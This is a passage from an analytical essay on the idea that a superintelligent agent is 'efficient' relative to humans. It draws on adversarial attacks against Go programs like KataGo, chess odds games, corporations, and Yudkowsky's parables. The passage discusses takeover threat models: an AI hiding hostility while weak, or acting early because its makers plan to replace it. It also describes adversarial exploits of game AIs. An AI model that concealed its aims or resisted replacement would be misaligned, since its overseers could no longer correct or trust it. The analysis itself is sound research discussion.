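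Other Go programs had the same weakness. Pelrine beat both KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but one of the researchers, commenting on a LessWrong post about the results, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the best 250.

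KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained the likely cause in the same discussion. A group of stones survives as long as it has "liberties", empty points next to it. Wu thinks the network counts liberties by passing totals from each point to its neighbours. When a group forms a ring, the totals can circulate, so the network counts the same liberties several times and judges the group to be safe. When Wu edited such positions to break the ring, the misjudgement went away. Large rings of this kind probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training against itself did little to correct KataGo's method. Its average strength was therefore a poor guide to how often it would misjudge these positions.

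### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions taken from the attack. This change nearly eliminated the original adversary's wins, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against the updated program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version, including the earlier results of Wang and colleagues.

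| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
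| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rise between 2023 and 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, none of the defended programs was safe from new attacks, and most of the successful attacks again relied on a ring. The transformer result also suggests that Wu's explanation is incomplete, because a transformer isn't the type of network he blamed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots.

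They also proposed a standard that resembles instrumental efficiency. A program is "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never consistently get a much better result by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person must choose the better move deliberately and without hindsight. This standard is easier for the person than Arbital's definition, because the observer tells them when to step in. None of the programs met it, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could defend against the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing a few weak stones inside the ring.

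### Machine help and fixed opponents

Defenders of efficiency can reply that people didn't find this weakness by themselves. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Finding it took more than 2,000 days of computing time on a graphics processor. Yudkowsky specifies an observer without machine assistance, so KataGo might not seem to be a counterexample.

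A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly objected to crediting humans with the wins. The author replied that this was ordinary preparation, and that if you studied Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, found a winning reply to one of his openings and played it, you would still have beaten him.

A better answer is that the researchers needed a machine to learn how to bring about these positions, which are rare in normal play, but nobody needed one to see the right move once a position was on the board. An amateur watching KataGo play in 2019 could have named a better move than KataGo's if such a position had come up. The researchers also built a strange position by hand in which Black can always win by following a simple rule. When KataGo played both sides from that position, Black lost 40% of the time.

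The reply is stronger against the claim that people could predict KataGo's errors in advance. Nobody could have said when it would go wrong before the study, but Pelrine could afterwards, even though the programs he played hadn't changed. An agent can therefore stop being efficient relative to people without becoming any weaker, because someone publishes its mistakes. Anyone who calls an agent efficient relative to humanity has to allow for everything people might discover about it with their tools.

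A second reply is that KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats. Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed program, so the same trick would work as well in the fifteenth game as in the first. A person who lost this way would soon start watching for rings. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the "superhuman with bugs" stage arises only when an AI has little or no ability to improve itself.

The work on defences supports this reply up to a point. KataGo needed very little retraining to resist an attack it had seen, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences. But each new attack worked until the program had trained against it, even though to a human the later attacks looked much like the earlier ones and were no harder to stop. A machine that could study its own losses and work out what they had in common might do much better. Tseng and colleagues suggest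 defences that update the program while attackers are still looking for a weakness, but they tested only programs that stayed fixed during play.

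## What the idea is used to argue, and the objections

Yudkowsky mostly uses the idea of efficiency to reject other people's forecasts about AI. He thinks these forecasts often assume that a very capable machine will miss something an ordinary person can see.

### Plans that an audience can improve on

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an inventor tells an AI called Ultron to promote world peace and Ultron sets out to exterminate all life on Earth. Its plan is to lift a city into the sky with rockets and drop it like a meteor, while flying robots guard the city and fight the heroes. Many people in the audience can think of a better way to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest asking whether a dangerously smart AI would think of one too.

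In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether Ultron could have used more effective methods. It gave a long list that included engineering a virus. They add that if GPT-4o only got the idea from the internet, then Ultron wasn't clever enough to look there.

The Ultron argument assumes very little, because the machine only has to notice what a cinema audience notices. The argument doesn't show that the machine would choose a virus or want to kill anyone. GPT-4o also had help from a question that hinted at a better plan, and a model that can list improvements when asked may not look for them when it acts.

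A commenter on the Arbital page applied the idea to beliefs. Machines in films often can't understand love or self-sacrifice. Anyone who knew about this limitation could predict the machine's mistakes about people, so an epistemically efficient agent wouldn't have it. But the agent could understand love and still not care about it.

### Outwitting the machine or talking it round

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a film in which a ten-year-old checkmates Magnus Carlsen by playing "illogical" moves that no professional would consider. They think people make the same mistake when they propose to outsmart a superintelligence with tricks that even a human opponent would see coming.

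This argument is easy to overstate. One reader of Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) described a colleague who would deal with a dangerous AI by pulling the plug, and failing that with a nuclear bomb or a sledgehammer. The reader answered that a superintelligence would by definition have prepared for any plan you can come up with. But efficiency implies only that the machine has considered the plug at least as carefully as you have. It might still be unable to protect the plug, just as a chess player can see checkmate coming and be unable to stop it.

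Other people hope to persuade the machine. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes publishing a message on the internet for any future AI to read, whoever builds it and whatever its goals, meant to convince even a paperclip maximizer that it has an interest in preserving human lives. An efficient maximizer doesn't need the message if its argument is sound, because it can work out the argument for itself, and you shouldn't expect it to fall for an unsound one.

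The message could still help if an AI reads it before becoming efficient, or if it gives the AI new information. For example, people might offer a maximizer steel in return for their safety and prove that they will keep their word. The maximizer might not have been able to work out their intentions on its own. Efficiency is therefore a reason to doubt that people can argue an AI out of its plan, but it doesn't rule out bargaining.

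### Why corporations are not superintelligences

Some people call corporations superintelligences and conclude that they are the real threat, or at least as serious a threat as machines. Yudkowsky rejects this on the efficiency page. He argues that you could dismiss out of hand a claim to predict 10% changes in the share prices of large companies, but not a claim that a company could do 10% better by its own standards, such as future cash flow.

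A company's share price can be efficient even when the company is badly run. Share prices often rise immediately after a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many traders had known for years was a mistake. The traders couldn't profit by correcting the mistake, because buying a company's shares doesn't improve its management.

Yudkowsky adds that if economic theory predicted that companies were instrumentally efficient, you could solve any design problem by paying one of them. For example, a well-written contract would get you the best nuclear power plant anyone could imagine.

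Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives more detail on what companies do well. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can share the work. But a company the size of Microsoft probably would not have played Go much better in 2010 than its best player could alone. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "The World", a crowd of players who chose their moves together.

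Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Very few companies use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. He suggests the forecasts might embarrass overconfident managers.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reaches a milder conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, better thinking, or many minds working together. Corporations are closest to the third, collective kind, but Bostrom reserves the term for groups far more capable than any that exist today.

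Yudkowsky's evidence shows that corporations are inefficient. To conclude that they aren't superintelligences, he also has to assume that every superintelligence is efficient, but elsewhere on the page he claims only the converse, that an agent efficient in every domain is almost surely superintelligent. KataGo was much better at Go than any human and still made errors that people learned to predict. A machine could be far better than people at nearly everything and still have some predictable weaknesses. The conclusion about corporations holds without the efficiency argument, since nobody thinks a company is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

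The comparison is also harder once companies use AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, set such companies aside in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* to keep the question simple. A company that let an efficient AI make all its decisions could become efficient too.

### The parable of Mr. Humman

Yudkowsky published *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* in November 2025. Its main character, Mr. Humman, plays chess at a small-town club and believes he belongs to a "top tier" of players, none of whom is really better than the others. He gives himself a 40% chance of beating a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, who wins while also playing two other people and editing an essay.

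Humman puts the result down to luck and offers to team up with Assi, arguing that two players must have different strengths. Assi replies that Humman surely knows many things that Assi doesn't, but not about chess.

A young woman called Tessa tries to explain Elo ratings to Humman. These predict the result of a game from the difference between the players' ratings:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

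Assi's title requires a rating of 2400, so Humman would need about 2330 to have a 40% chance against him. Ratings work because chess skill is mostly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Humman admits that Assi is faster but not that he plays better moves. He makes the same argument about AI, claiming that humans have reached the top tier of intelligence and that machines can only be quicker. The story ends when two mosquito-sized robots kill Humman and Tessa.

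Humman also expects machines to employ people because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at producing everything. In Tessa's example, one country needs an hour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun, while another needs two minutes for a sausage and one minute for a bun. If the slow country trades a sausage for a bun, it saves an hour and the fast country saves a minute. But if transport or checking for bad sausages takes the fast country more than a minute, it will stop trading. Efficiency doesn't settle whether machines would employ people, because you might do useful work for an agent whose decisions you could never improve.

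One commenter objected that Tessa assumes some moves are better than others regardless of the opponent. A move might work against cautious players and fail against aggressive ones, as rock beats scissors but loses to paper. The commenter cited *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top in which height represents skill, and players higher up beat those lower down. Width represents the variety of styles at each level, which can beat one another in circles. The shape narrows as play approaches perfection, so Humman was right that such circles exist but wrong to expect them mainly among the best players.

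In Go, KataGo would beat any novice, but the adversarial program beat KataGo, and a novice beat the adversarial program. So even a large advantage in general skill doesn't guarantee that a player is efficient relative to every weaker player.

This doesn't help Humman much. Another commenter pointed out that he is far from playing perfectly, and that between two players picked at random, the difference in skill will usually matter more than style. Humman could give Assi useful advice only if he knew a particular weakness in Assi's play, and he doesn't know one.

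### Whether arguments about AI risk need efficiency

The most important objection comes from a commenter on the Arbital page, who had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on epistemic efficiency. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, whereas efficiency roughly means being smarter in every way. The commenter saw no reason why the safety problem, or the economic value of AI, should change in kind once a system became efficient. The commenter thought efficiency would be enough to produce many interesting effects, but that almost none of them required it.

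The commenter is unnamed in GreaterWrong's copy of the page but mentions earlier disagreements with Yudkowsky about safety. The commenter thought an idealised corporation was a better comparison for AI than an idealised human, though neither was great. Many solutions to the AI alignment problem might also work for organisations, whether or not organisations are efficient.

The commenter even thought that assuming an AI was smarter in every way would make the safety problem easier, and was willing to assume that the AI was epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate. Presumably such an AI would at least not misunderstand its instructions in ways a graduate could predict.

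The reply, which reads like Yudkowsky's, concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". It defends the idea as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, with precedents in markets and games. The idea is also a short answer to people who expect a powerful AI to pursue a goal in a way a human could improve on, and it helps distinguish superintelligences from corporations.

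The concession is right. The companion page on corporations mentions that tobacco companies have acted "psychopathically" towards the rest of the world. These companies did great harm without being efficient. An AI could do the same if it were very good at a few dangerous things, such as breaking into computers, even if it made obvious mistakes at others.

The reply then overreaches with the claim that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain "is not relevant", because such an AI can't even play superhuman chess. This contradicts the page's own description of chess programs as superhuman but not fully efficient.

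### Winning with fewer pieces

An efficient machine won't necessarily beat you. You can't improve on a perfect tic-tac-toe player's moves, but you can easily draw. If you start far enough ahead, you can even beat a player whose moves you couldn't improve on. Chess players can test this with odds games, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares use such games to explain what a mental advantage means, and say that Magnus Carlsen would probably beat you even without one of his rooks.

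The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played handicap games against Stockfish, which had an estimated rating of 3549. titotal's own rating was about 1100, which gives roughly a one in 1.3 million chance of winning a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it started without two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it started without a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win, a win rate of about 2%.

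titotal didn't need to find better moves for Stockfish, only to avoid serious blunders and trade pieces. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began with 39 points against 30. After both sides had traded all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, so the lead had grown from 30% to 50%. A missing rook mattered less because rooks start in the corners and often do little until later in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

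titotal concluded that humanity might defeat a much smarter AI if it caught the AI early, while the AI still depended on people for electricity and computers. But titotal warned that chess says little about how large an advantage people would need, because the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which favour the smarter side.

Stockfish was also a poor opponent for this test because it searches for the best move against an opponent who replies well. Suppose one move leaves it eight points behind with a 1% chance of winning, while another leaves it ten points behind but sets a trap that gives it a 10% chance. Stockfish tends to choose the first move, although the second is better against a person who makes mistakes. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, finding the best move in odds games matters much less than keeping up the tension, and the engine often has to enter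 an even worse position to create chances.

Leela's developers built versions for this kind of play. They first used ordinary networks with a setting called "contempt", but these played worse as more material was missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the problem was worst without bishops, because the networks seemed to play as if the missing bishops were still there.

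Networks trained for odds games did much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one of them played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. With the same handicap, Komodo Dragon, an ordinary engine, had won only three of 21 games against grandmasters and lost ten.

On 29 November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook against players in Jerusalem whose average rating was 2166. It won 18, drew eight and lost five. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Every player who won had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The winners simplified the position, much as titotal had.

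In faster games, Leela can beat some of the world's best players. Kaufman (2025) reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook, and by 14 to 2 when it started without a knight. Nakamura drew a match against a version of Leela that started without its queen.

In March 2026, Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs, offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games in a row. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. With three minutes per player plus one second per move, several grandmasters and nine International Masters failed. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman expected Leela's results to get worse with each extra minute.

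Leela's success shows that Stockfish was not choosing the best way to beat a fallible opponent. If Stockfish's goal was to beat titotal, it was inefficient in odds games, because a good chess coach could have recommended in advance that it avoid trades and complicate the position. If its goal was only to play well against perfect replies, its choices weren't errors relative to that goal. Either way, titotal's results underestimate what a very strong player can do with fewer pieces.

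They don't overturn titotal's main point, since Leela still lost five games in Jerusalem and a match to Xiong. With a large enough advantage, and especially with time to think, a weaker player can beat a much better one.

Readers of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. This is an efficiency argument. If you can see that an early rebellion would fail, an efficient AI can see it too and will wait if waiting is the better plan. But it may not be able to wait, for example because its makers are about to replace it, and then even the best available plan could fail.

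### How far present AI is from general efficiency

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many questions, but they are much further from efficiency across all domains. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3% of the projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met it on 2.5%.

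The professionals therefore did better on 58.7% of the projects. If Claude was trying to do the work as well as possible, those projects are evidence that it is not instrumentally efficient relative to specialists in their own fields. Someone without a specialist's training might not have improved on Claude's work.

Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an agent is efficient. The index compares finished projects, so an agent could match the professional on every one and still make a mistake that the professional would have caught.
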